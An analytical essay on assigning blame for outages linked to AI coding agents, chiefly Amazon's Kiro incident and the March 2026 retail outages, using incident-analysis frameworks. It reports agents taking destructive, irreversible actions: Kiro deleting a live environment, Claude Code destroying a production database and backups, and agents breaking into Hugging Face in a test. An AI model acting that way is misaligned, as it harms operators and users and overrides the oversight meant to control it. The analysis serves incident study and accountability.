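Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a production incident. The nearest experiments give people and agents the same tasks on the same web pages, which contain dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they did not intend, such as an unwanted subscription. The results conflict. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and five agents did so between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time. In *DECEPTICON* (2025), 200 people fell for them in 31% to 33% of tasks, while the agents did so in more than 70%.

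Both studies date from 2025, and newer agents may do better or worse. Their conflicting results suggest that the answer depends heavily on the pages and agents chosen, so a claim that a person would have made the same mistake needs to be tested in the system where the mistake happened. That test should probably also include people working with an agent, because for many engineers the realistic alternative to an unattended agent is one whose commands they approve. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had participants do some tasks alone and supervise an agent on others.

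## Dividing the cause between the agent, the people and the system

Amazon claimed that a person could have made the same mistake as its Kiro agent, which was involved in an AWS outage in December 2025. The company has published no comparison between agents and engineers, and outsiders cannot run one on its systems, so they can judge the claim only by its logic and by two short accounts of the outage.

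### Two accounts of the outage

The outage became widely known through the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published on 20 February 2026. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use to explore their AWS costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (the set of cloud resources it was working on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also said that Amazon treats its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gives them the same permissions.

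Amazon published a blog post correcting the article, although, as GeekWire pointed out, the article had already included the company's main defence. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It added that the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

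| Point | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | AI tools were involved by "coincidence"; no comment on who chose the deletion |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Permissions | Kiro had its operator's permissions | The engineer's were "broader than expected" |
| Second approval | Normally needed, but not in this case | Peer review became mandatory afterwards |
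| Cause | Errors involving AI tools | User error |
| Second event | Also at AWS | Elsewhere in Amazon |

Both sides accept that an AI tool was involved, that the interruption affected a cost-management service in mainland China, and that it was far smaller than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025. They dispute the cause and the location of the second event. They may also dispute the length, but Amazon has neither confirmed nor rejected the 13-hour figure. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon also does not accept the word "outage".

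No public record settles whether Kiro chose the deletion, what the engineers had asked it to do, or whether anyone approved the step. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Later summaries filled some of these gaps with details neither side had given. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry, states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". But the newspaper's sources said engineers allowed the changes, and Amazon said nothing blocked them because the engineer's permissions were too broad.

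### The second event

The Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered "at least two" outages involving AI tools. Three employees said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first said, "In both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and added that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false" in its blog post.

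In its first statement, Amazon assigned a cause to "both instances", but someone who read only the blog post would probably conclude that there had been one incident. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS. This makes the statements consistent, because an incident in another division need not have affected any AWS service. But "customer facing" is an odd qualification if the incident had nothing to do with AWS, and a reader could easily take it to mean that an internal AWS service had failed.

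Amazon therefore disputes where the second event happened, and the newspaper did not accept its denial. In March, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* repeated that AWS had suffered at least two incidents linked to AI coding assistants. One of the newspaper's original sources, a senior AWS employee, had said "we've already seen at least two production outages", but "we" could mean either AWS or Amazon as a whole.

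Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters made the dispute harder to follow by writing that the newspaper had reported two outages in December. The newspaper had dated only the Kiro outage to that month.

### Could any developer tool have done it?

Amazon's argument is that the outage required a role with too much power, and that anyone or anything using the role could have done the same damage. There are four combinations to consider:

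| Role | Who acts | Outage? |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | Kiro | Yes |
| Narrow | Kiro | No, if the narrow role blocks the deletion |
| Narrow | Engineer or script | No, for the same reason |
| Too broad | Engineer or script | Possible, but nobody knows how likely |

If Amazon is right about the role, the first two rows show that the broad permission was necessary. To show that AI made no difference, Amazon would have to compare the first row with the last, but it has said only that an outage in the last row is possible. That is true almost by definition, since a role that permits deletion permits it for every user, and it does not show that another tool or person would have deleted anything.

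An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that step into it, and a colleague can read the script before it runs. An engineer might well have chosen deletion, because rebuilding from scratch is a common way to repair a test environment. On a live service, most engineers would probably first ask how long the rebuild would take.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this requires the rate of incidents per change for agents and for people, and Amazon published neither. It may be able to calculate both, since employees told the Financial Times that it closely tracks the use of AI tools and has a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

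The role's history would also help. If engineers had used it by hand for 300 similar repairs without deleting a live environment, their true rate of such deletions would very likely be below 1%. That history would be no use if someone had misconfigured the role the day before, and Amazon has not said how long it was misconfigured.

The adoption target also suggests the strongest version of the "coincidence" argument, which is that when most developers use AI tools, AI will be present in many incidents it did not cause. This would be a good answer if the only evidence of Kiro's involvement were that the engineer had it open at the time, but the newspaper's sources say Kiro issued the deletion itself, and if they are right, the argument fails.

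In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) gives a reason to doubt that agents are like other tools or like colleagues. He argues that agents make different mistakes from people and pursue goals in ways people would not expect. People can usually predict what their colleagues will do, partly because an unpredictable employee would not keep the job long. He expects more advanced models to be harder to predict.

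His main example is a security test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and he extrapolates from it to routine operations. The Kiro outage is a weak example of unexpected behaviour, since deleting and recreating an environment is a familiar repair and the senior AWS employee called both outages "entirely foreseeable". But companies give engineers broad permissions partly because they trust the engineers' judgment, and an agent that inherits those permissions has not earned that trust.

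AWS does not always describe agents as ordinary tools either. By December 2026, its chief executive was presenting them as the cloud's "new customers", according to Furrier's *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (2026).

### Permissions as the thing to fix

Amazon's argument is much stronger as advice about what to fix, which does not require knowing what an engineer would have done. An operator cannot be sure what a model will choose next time, and the next version may choose differently. But the operator can narrow a role's permissions so that the deletion fails whether a person or an agent attempts it. The replications by Wang and colleagues offer some support, because differences between environments and tasks explained far more of the variation in harm than differences between models.

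An agent that repairs environments needs permission to change them, and some permitted changes can do as much damage as a deletion. Amazon makes and sells Kiro, so it can change the agent's behaviour as well as its permissions. Other companies that use Kiro would want to know whether it tends to choose deletion, and they can't learn that from the label "user error".

Amazon announced "numerous safeguards" and named two, staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Both go beyond correcting a misconfigured role. If the role were the whole cause, correcting it and checking the others would be enough.

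How much peer review adds depends on what the reviewer approves. If the reviewer approves only who gets access, the review is another check on roles, which fits Amazon's diagnosis. If the reviewer approves each change, they would see a plan to delete a live environment and could stop it. In that case, Amazon is also guarding against bad decisions by whoever uses the role, whether an engineer or an agent.

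Employees said that engineers normally needed a second person's approval, but it is unclear whether this was mandatory before the outage. If it was a firm rule, someone bypassed it or the system failed to enforce it. If it was only a custom until after the outage, the engineers broke no rule, and more of the responsibility lies with whoever decided not to require approval. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, describes the sign-off as a requirement of Kiro itself, which would make its absence a matter of the tool's settings.

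Adding peer review after an incident does not amount to admitting that the AI was at fault, because peer review would also catch a tired engineer's mistake. Elsewhere in Amazon, some rules apply specifically to AI. Steve Tarcza, a director at Amazon Stores, said in April 2026 that a person must approve every change an AI makes, even publishing a document. He also said that his team handles deployments with deterministic software, which follows fixed steps, instead of AI. *Amazon's Internal Probe* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports both remarks. Tarcza works in retail, so his remarks are not evidence about what happened at AWS, but they show that some of Amazon's engineers treat agents differently from other developer tools.

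### Three types of causal factor

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors are design and development choices that stay the same from task to task, such as training, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a task, including how the user defined it, which tools the agent had and what information it could access. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The researchers infer these errors from the agent's outputs and behaviour, and do not assume that agents think as people do.

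Applied to the AWS outage, the framework has gaps in every row:

| Type | Factor | What the public accounts give | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training | Nothing | Whether it favoured rebuilding over smaller repairs |
| System | System prompt | Nothing | Any rule about deletions |
| System | Scaffolding | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Whether it asked this time, and who answered |
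| Contextual | Task | To resolve an issue "without intervention" | The exact request and any limits in it |
| Contextual | Tools | A role that was too broad; no second approval | Who set up the role, and when |
| Contextual | Information | Nothing | Whether the agent could tell that the environment was live |
| Cognitive | Observation and understanding | Nothing | Whether it took a live environment for a disposable one |
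| Cognitive | Decision | It judged deletion the best course | Which alternatives it considered |
| Cognitive | Action | The deletion went through | Whether the rebuild failed or was only slow |

The row on tools has the most detail, and it supports Amazon's explanation. People who rely on the public evidence will tend to blame the permissions, partly because nobody has described much else. The other factors may have been present even where the table is blank. Amazon's internal postmortem and Kiro's activity log could probably fill most of the blanks.

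The most important missing detail may be about authorisation. A role determines what Kiro can do, while the authorisation setting determines whether it requests authorisation first. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. Broad permissions alone would not disable that request. Either someone approved the deletion, someone had configured Kiro not to request authorisation, or the safeguard failed.

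Wondrasek states that the default "was overridden". The senior employee's remark that engineers let the agent work without intervention fits this, but Amazon has not confirmed it. If an engineer read a clear request to delete a live environment and approved it, "user error" would be a fair description. If the request was vague, Kiro's design would also have contributed.

Recovery time also matters. If the service had come back in two minutes, the same deletion would probably never have made the news. How long recovery took depended at least partly on how AWS had built the service, which Kiro did not control and the engineer may not have controlled either.

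Because the framework focuses on the agent, people appear in it mainly as the source of tasks and permissions. Ezell and colleagues drew on an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers people and organisations better. It has four levels, and the AWS case might fit them as follows:

- Unsafe act: the agent deleted the environment.
- Precondition: the engineer's role was broader than expected.
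- Supervision: nobody had to give a second approval.
- Organisational influence: Amazon was pressing its developers to use AI.

The last entry is a guess. The target existed, but nobody has reported that it influenced the engineers in this case.

### What "human error" explains

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are the errors of people in direct contact with a system, such as pilots and control-room operators, and the effects of these errors appear almost at once. Latent failures come from designers and managers and can go unnoticed for years until something else triggers them.

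A misconfigured role is a latent failure, whoever set it up. The active failure was the deletion, which the agent carried out, according to the newspaper. Amazon's explanation covers only the role. It also leaves unclear which "user" made the error, because the person who configured the role may not have been the engineer who ran Kiro.

Reason also separated slips, in which a person carries out a sound plan badly, from mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong. Kiro seems to have done what it set out to do, so its error was probably in the plan. A confirmation box that catches mistyped commands would not help much against that kind of error, because the agent meant to run the command, but a reviewer who understands the plan might notice the problem.

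In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that finding a human error should be the start of an investigation, and that investigators should ask why the action made sense to the person at the time. He contrasts this with an older view that treats the error as the explanation. An investigator following Dekker would ask who had expected the engineer's permissions to be narrower, why they were not, and why nobody had noticed. At PocketOS, a token similarly allowed more than the company's founder thought it did.

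Blaming "AI error" ends an inquiry just as early, without explaining why deletion looked like the best course to the agent or why nothing stopped it. If Cook is right that disasters need several faults at once, the broad role, the missing approval, the agent's choice and the slow rebuild may each have been necessary. In a public statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon did blame its systems as well as an engineering team's error for one incident on its shopping site.

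### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame for events they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, and headlines blamed human error. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident.

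The second example is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model.

Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

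Amazon defended Kiro in a similar way. The company told CRN that "Kiro puts developers in control", because they configure what it can do. By that standard, developers are responsible for anything Kiro does within its permissions, so its decision to delete could not count as an AI error even if it was reckless.

The AWS outage fits Elish's idea only partly. Amazon has not named the engineer, and no public report mentions a punishment. The engineer may also have had a good deal of control, for example over whether Kiro asked before acting. Elish's term describes people who lacked that control, so whether it applies depends on facts Amazon has not released.

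Elish also points out that "human error" usually means the operator's error, although designers are human too. Jerome Lederer, a specialist in air safety, objected to the label in 1974 and proposed more specific ones, such as pilot error induced by the design of the aircraft. A similar label might suit the AWS case. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gives an agent all of its operator's permissions. If so, someone at Amazon chose an arrangement in which the agent inherits any error in an engineer's role.

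Peer review could create new crumple zones. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally decreases as automation increases, and that their skills decline with disuse. A reviewer who approves dozens of an agent's changes a day is in a similar position. When one of those changes fails, a person will be on record as having approved it. A company can reduce this risk by showing reviewers the consequences of a change in plain terms, and by blocking the most destructive actions instead of relying on someone to notice them.

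### Why the shares do not add up

Dividing the cause of an outage into percentages, such as 60% user error and 40% AI error, is misleading when the factors do harm only in combination.

Suppose that with the broad role, an agent would delete the live environment in 10% of repair jobs and an engineer in 2%, and that with a narrow role neither could. These figures are invented. Narrowing the role would prevent all of the agent's deletions, while giving the work to engineers would prevent

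(10% − 2%) / 10% = 80%

of them. The role therefore accounts for 100% of the harm and the choice of agent for 80%, a total of 180%. The arithmetic is right, because most of these deletions need both the broad role and the agent, and so count towards both. If the engineer's rate were also 10%, the agent's figure would fall to zero and Amazon's argument would be correct.

A formula from game theory, the Shapley value, forces the shares to add up to 100%. It starts with an engineer and a narrow role, introduces the two changes in each possible order, and averages their effects:

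| Order | Added by the broad role | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role first | 2 points | 8 points |
| Agent first | 10 points | 0 points |
| Average | 6 points | 4 points |

The result is 60% for the role and 40% for the agent. But the averaging is only a convention, and the split does not measure what a repair would achieve. A postmortem is more useful if it states how much harm each repair would have prevented, even though those figures overlap.

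### If everyone contributed, who is responsible?

A long list of contributing factors may let everyone escape responsibility. The engineer can blame the role, the administrator can blame the agent, Kiro's developers can blame the engineer's settings, and the managers can blame all of them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. One of her examples, which Elish also discusses, is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals became hard to see.

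Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" as a separate barrier to accountability. Blaming an agent is easier still, because it appears to have made its own decision. Hochstein expects a serious outage in which agents try to repair a fault, make it worse, and keep acting while people struggle to regain control. He writes that he has "no idea" how people will respond to the agents' role afterwards. According to the newspaper's sources, the Kiro outage was a small example of an agent trying to repair a fault and making it worse.

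Nissenbaum distinguishes accountability from liability to pay compensation. Compensation can be divided, so that one party pays less if another pays more, but several people can each be fully accountable for the same harm. A long list of causes therefore does not have to reduce anyone's responsibility. An agent cannot be held accountable for its part, so the people who built and deployed it have to be.

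To use such a list, an investigator can ask who was able to change each factor and whether they had a duty to do so. For the AWS outage, the questions might be:

- Who configured the engineer's role, and who was supposed to check it?
- Did the engineer turn off Kiro's request for authorisation, or approve the deletion?
- Had Kiro's developers tested how it handles deletions on live systems?
- Who decided that agents should have all their operators' permissions?
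- Did the team behind Cost Explorer know how long a rebuild would take?

Some of these people will have done nothing wrong. Others may have less of an excuse if the outage was as foreseeable as the senior employee said. When "user error" is the sole cause given, only one or two unnamed employees have to answer questions, so more people can avoid scrutiny than with a list of causes.

The objection is stronger in practice than in theory. A postmortem that lists twelve factors and assigns none of them gives nobody a reason to act. Google's sample postmortem avoids this by naming an owner for each repair. This is compatible with a blameless review because it gives the owner work to do without punishing them for the incident. Someone outside the review should decide separately whether anyone faces discipline or pays for the damage.

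## Writing the public account, and the pressures on it

A postmortem that names an owner for each repair is usually internal. Customers and reporters get a much shorter account that managers, lawyers and press officers may have edited. In March 2026, reporters obtained internal papers about a run of outages on Amazon's shopping site, and Amazon then published its own account, so outsiders can compare the two.

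### From briefing note to blog post

Amazon's site had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting retold by Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* puts the reported damage at 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours, and Amazon reportedly lost another 6.3 million orders.

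The explanation changed several times within about a week:

| When | Text | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Apology to shoppers | Not mentioned |
| Soon after | Explanation to the press | Not mentioned; Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" |
| Before 10 March | First version of an internal briefing note | "GenAI-assisted changes" a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025 |
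| By 10 March | Later version of the note | Phrase reportedly gone |
| About 11 March | Spokesperson's statement | In one incident, "an agent" gave an engineer bad advice |
| 11 March | Blog post | In one incident, "an AI tool" gave the advice; cause "unrelated to AI" |

Transport Topics' *Amazon Web Outage Strands Customers* reported the apology, and Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, quoted the line about a code deployment. Neither statement mentioned AI, which is unsurprising so soon after an outage.

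In the briefing note for a weekly meeting of retail technology teams on 10 March, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault spread widely. According to Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, they listed generative AI as a contributing factor and said Amazon was still working out how engineers could use it safely.

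It is unclear who first reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI. Roytburg credits the Financial Times, which she writes had seen both versions. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) credits CNBC. Both outlets may have seen the change independently, or one of the credits may be wrong. The reason for the deletion is unknown. An executive may have wanted to hide an embarrassing finding, or an engineer may have checked the incidents and decided the phrase was wrong. The note's edit history and the separate review of each incident could help show which.

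CNBC also saw a note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who ran the meeting. According to Roytburg, Treadwell acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and he promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Tech Brew reports that Business Insider obtained a document tying one store outage to Q, Amazon's AI coding assistant. That outage may be the incident with the outdated wiki, since Amazon counts only one incident that involved AI, but Amazon has not named the tool.

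The spokesperson quoted in Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* called the source of the advice "an agent", while Amazon called it "an AI tool" in its blog post. Roytburg quotes the "agent" wording as if it came from the post, so either Amazon edited the post or she mixed up the two statements. A person acted on the advice in both versions, so the wording makes little difference to the cause, but "AI tool" makes the connection with Amazon's agent products less obvious.

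In the post, Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages, that AWS was involved, and that engineers working with AI tools faced new approval requirements. It added that the Financial Times had "corrected some of its initial assertions" but did not say which, so a reader can't tell whether the newspaper withdrew something central or fixed a detail.

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes, and Amazon told Rogelberg that they would not. But Canadian Occupational Safety, drawing on reports about internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, with additional approvals, more documentation and automated checks. These rules seem to cover all changes to those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI. If so, Amazon is right that no new rule singles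 out AI, but an engineer using AI on the payment system still needs more approvals than before. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* repeats the disputed sign-off rule as fact.

### How many of the outages involved AI

The two sides were partly counting different things:

| What someone might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Outages that week that involved AI-written code | None, according to Amazon |
| Outages that week that AI caused | None, according to Amazon, but arguably one |
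| Outages that week in which AI tools had any part | One, according to Amazon |
| Incidents since the third quarter of 2025 with "GenAI-assisted changes" | Enough for staff to write of a trend; no public figure |

"GenAI-assisted changes" covers much more than "AI-written code". An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if they typed every character themselves. The wiki incident therefore fits the briefing note's phrase but not the claim Amazon was denying.

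Amazon's post also covers only outages "over the course of a week", while the staff note looks back over several months. A count of one for a week in March is no evidence about the previous autumn. Both documents could be accurate, but a reader who saw only the post would underestimate the problems that had worried Amazon's staff.

AI may also contribute by increasing the pace of work. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that tools like Q help engineers produce more code faster, but may disrupt the systems for checking and deploying it. AI could therefore be part of the reason a hurried reviewer misses a fault, even one that a colleague wrote by hand. Amazon's statement that only one incident involved AI tools "in any way" seems to rule this out, but it is hard to see how the company could have checked in six days.

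The claim that no incident involved AI-written code raises a similar doubt, since logs may not show code pasted from a chat assistant. Amazon may have asked the engineers, but it has not described how it reached this conclusion.

### Reasons to play AI's part down

Amazon sells the kind of tool that gave the advice. In its February coverage of the Kiro dispute, GeekWire noted that the company's sales of agents to AWS customers make stories about AI-caused outages "particularly unwelcome". Treadwell was more personally connected, having co-signed a November 2025 memo that made Kiro the recommended AI development tool for Amazon's engineers and ruled out support for additional outside tools, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

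Yet whatever reason Treadwell had to protect Kiro, it did not stop him from writing to staff in March that the safeguards for generative AI were incomplete. No published document shows that commercial interest shaped Amazon's account, but if it did, it probably did so later, when the company was writing for the public.

Adoption targets could also affect internal accounts, because a manager who has to meet one has little reason to volunteer that AI broke something. Besides the target for weekly AI use, Amazon expected most teams to release software three times as fast and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold, according to People Matters. Senior leaders tracked the results.

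Amazon staff felt pressure to use AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that employees worried managers were watching how many tokens they used, although Amazon had told them this would not count in performance reviews. Amazon also ran KiroRank, a leaderboard of AI use, until 29 May, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because it had achieved its purpose, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste. Some admitted cheating, including one who cheated after managers complained that they were not using AI enough.

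Amazon's engineering leaders later conceded part of this criticism. In October, their memo *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, published by Terkowitz (2026), called measures such as token use and tool adoption "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could do harm. The leaders still maintained that the measures correlate well with the results that matter.

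The cheating also makes records of AI use less reliable for investigators. If engineers ran Kiro on pointless tasks to climb a ranking, usage logs will show AI activity around incidents in which AI played no part. The targets could therefore make AI's role look larger in the data, even though they also discourage managers from reporting it.

Investors are another likely audience. Amazon projected $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $131 billion in 2025, and much of it was for AI. Shareholders might question that spending more closely if Amazon's own AI tools were breaking its store. That gives Amazon a reason to be defensive, but it is only an inference that this reason influenced its account.

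The legal motive for Amazon's wording looks weaker than people might assume. A merchant or shareholder who sued could quote "user error" as well as an admission that the AI tool had given bad advice, since companies often have to answer for mistakes their employees make at work. The wording matters more when the vendor and the operator are separate companies, because each could try to make the other pay. Nothing public links Amazon's wording to a lawsuit.

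Insurance gives operators a newer reason to be cautious about naming an agent as the cause of an incident. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning that ordinary cyber and liability policies may cover it without mentioning AI. Under such a policy, an operator may lose nothing by naming an agent. But insurers have begun to exclude AI risks, and an operator whose policy has such an exclusion could lose its claim by doing so. If the invented shop's policy excluded losses from an agent's actions, the shop would have good reason to agree with the vendor that the credential was to blame. If the policy were written specifically to cover AI, the shop would have reason to blame the agent instead.

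### Reasons to play it up

An operator may also want to blame a vendor. Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, attributed the PocketOS deletion to "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors" rather than simply to an AI deleting data. Crane may have sincerely believed this. An operator's interest in blaming a vendor is a reason to check the account, but not to reject it.

Managers inside a company can use AI in the same way. "The agent did it" is a more comfortable explanation than "we gave it an administrator credential" or "we laid off the people who knew this system". Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026, so it is natural to ask whether staffing contributed to the March outages. Roytburg and other critics discuss the cuts and the outages together, but no published evidence shows that the cuts led to the outages. There is also no documented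 case of Amazon's managers blaming AI to protect themselves, and the company did the opposite in public.

Accounts that blame AI get more publicity. The Financial Times' February article on Kiro stayed at the top of the news aggregator Techmeme for seven hours, according to GeekWire. In March, Olejnik posted that Amazon was holding a meeting about "AI breaking its systems", and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, replied "Proceed with caution". Both posts were too short to distinguish AI advice from AI-written code. Firms that sell debugging or access-control software also gain customers when people fear agents, so they have an interest in what their surveys find.

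### Evidence about how companies and workers explain failures

Showing that a motive changed an account would require evidence such as an internal email or testimony from the person who edited it. Research on other companies can at least show whether such distortion is common.

In *Attributions in the Board Room* (1983), Bettman and Weitz examined letters to shareholders in 181 annual reports. Companies attributed bad results to outside causes beyond their control more often than they attributed good results to such causes. Amazon's statements fit this pattern poorly because the engineer, the safeguards and the AI tools were all Amazon's own. The company had to blame something of its own, and it named its staff and systems instead of a product it sells.

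A later study suggests that denial may not even please investors. *Mea Culpa* (Lee, Peterson and Tiedens, 2004) found that companies that attributed bad results to causes within their control had higher share prices a year later. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may be more willing to admit mistakes.

Individual workers also have reasons to hide AI use. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports experiments in which people expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work. The expectation was correct, and it made people less willing to tell their managers. An engineer with the same worry might leave AI out of an incident report. But the participants were not engineers explaining an outage, and at Amazon the pressure was often to exaggerate AI use, as the employees who admitted cheating had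 done. An investigator probably needs to know what a company rewards before guessing whether its engineers will understate or exaggerate their use of AI.

### Quinn's argument about Amazon's rebuttals

Corey Quinn helps companies reduce their AWS bills and writes a satirical newsletter about AWS. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) infers Amazon's motive from how it responds to different kinds of outage. After an ordinary outage, AWS posts a terse entry on its status page and, if the outage was bad enough, a summary of what happened. Quinn praises this work and cannot recall AWS ever publishing a post to correct the Financial Times about an ordinary outage. After the newspaper linked outages to AI, Amazon published two such posts in three weeks.

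Quinn complains that Amazon credits AI when work goes well and blames people when it does not, and so spends more effort defending AI's reputation than its engineers'. He thinks a healthy company would accept that its tool had contributed and explain what it was changing. He does not argue that AI tools are especially dangerous or that Amazon has unusually many outages.

But a company is entitled to correct a false report. By Amazon's account, the newspaper did correct some of what it had first published, so at least part of the complaint seems to have had merit. Ordinary outage stories may also give Amazon less to correct, because reporters usually repeat the cause the company gives them. A fair test would be to find a prominent story that gave the wrong cause for an outage that didn't involve AI, and check whether Amazon disputed it. Quinn relies on his recollection instead of making that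 comparison.

Amazon has also fought with newspapers over other subjects. Mike Isaac, a New York Times reporter quoted by GeekWire, called the February post "the most prickly" response he had seen from the company in years. He compared it to the period when Jay Carney, a former White House press secretary, ran its public policy. This history makes the posts look less like a reaction specific to AI, although Isaac also found the February post unusual.

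Quinn's observation is reasonable evidence that Amazon cares more about stories that blame AI than about other outage stories, but it does little to show that those stories were right, since a company would be just as eager to rebut a false story that threatened an important product. His criticism of the wording is stronger, because Amazon could have corrected the claim about AI-written code and still accepted that bad advice from an AI tool had contributed to one outage.

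### The owner who blamed himself

Alexey Grigorev handled the deletion at DataTalks.Club, a learning community he founded, differently. He was moving another of his websites to AWS with Claude Code and wanted it to share infrastructure with the DataTalks.Club course platform. Claude advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but Grigorev went ahead. The agent later used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources, to destroy the live platform. This deleted 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards, along with their automatic backup snapshots. Grigorev eventually got the database back.

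Grigorev published the story himself, and he assigned the fault differently in different places. The title of his newsletter article, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, makes him the person who did it, but in the line below it, an AI agent executes the command. His post on X, which the blogger deepakness copied in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, begins "Claude Code wiped our production database" and directs readers to the newsletter. It is hard to know whether he chose the blunter wording to attract readers, but anyone who saw only the post would have got only the version that blames the AI.

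In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev took responsibility and did not blame the AI. He called the incident "a bit embarrassing because I teach Terraform". According to Fortune, the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real and which were safe to delete.

Grigorev's account is more believable because he admitted things that made him look careless, including ignoring good advice from the agent. He also had no AI product to protect and no employer to answer to. The story may even have helped him, since he writes and teaches about the subject.

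But an owner who takes all the blame can leave out useful information about the agent's behavior. The setup mistake explains how the agent could confuse duplicates with the live system, but not why it destroyed resources without checking which they were. Other Claude Code users have more to learn from the agent's failure to check, because they will make different setup mistakes.

### What a good public statement contains

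A public statement should let a reader work out what happened, what AI did, and how the company knows. Amazon's March post meets some of these needs:

| A reader needs | In Amazon's post | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| What failed, when and for how long | A few separate outages within a week | Dates, durations and lost orders |
| AI's part in each outage | Advice in one, AI-written code in none | Which outage and which tool |
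| The sequence of events | An engineer followed bad advice from an outdated wiki | What the advice was and what the engineer changed |
| Contributing factors | User error, and systems that let it spread | The advice itself, which Amazon calls unrelated to the cause |
| How the company found out | Nothing | Records checked, people asked and remaining doubts |
| What will change | A fix and updated internal guidance | The fix itself, and the reported 90-day reset |
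| What the company is correcting | Claims about AI-written code, AWS and approvals | What the newspaper had already corrected |
| The company's own interest | Nothing | Whether Amazon makes the tool |

The post is better than a bare denial because it describes the AI's part specifically enough for outsiders to argue about it, and admits that Amazon's own systems made the error worse. Its main flaw is the phrase "unrelated to AI", which contradicts the more informative sentence about the wiki. Amazon could have written that it considered the missing safeguard more important than the advice, and explained why.

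Some omissions are reasonable. A company may need to withhold details that would help an attacker, and it should not name the engineer. It also cannot know everything on the first day, so the short apology of 5 March was appropriate. The company can publish a fuller statement once it has checked its records, and date each version so that readers can see changes in wording, such as from "agent" to "AI tool".

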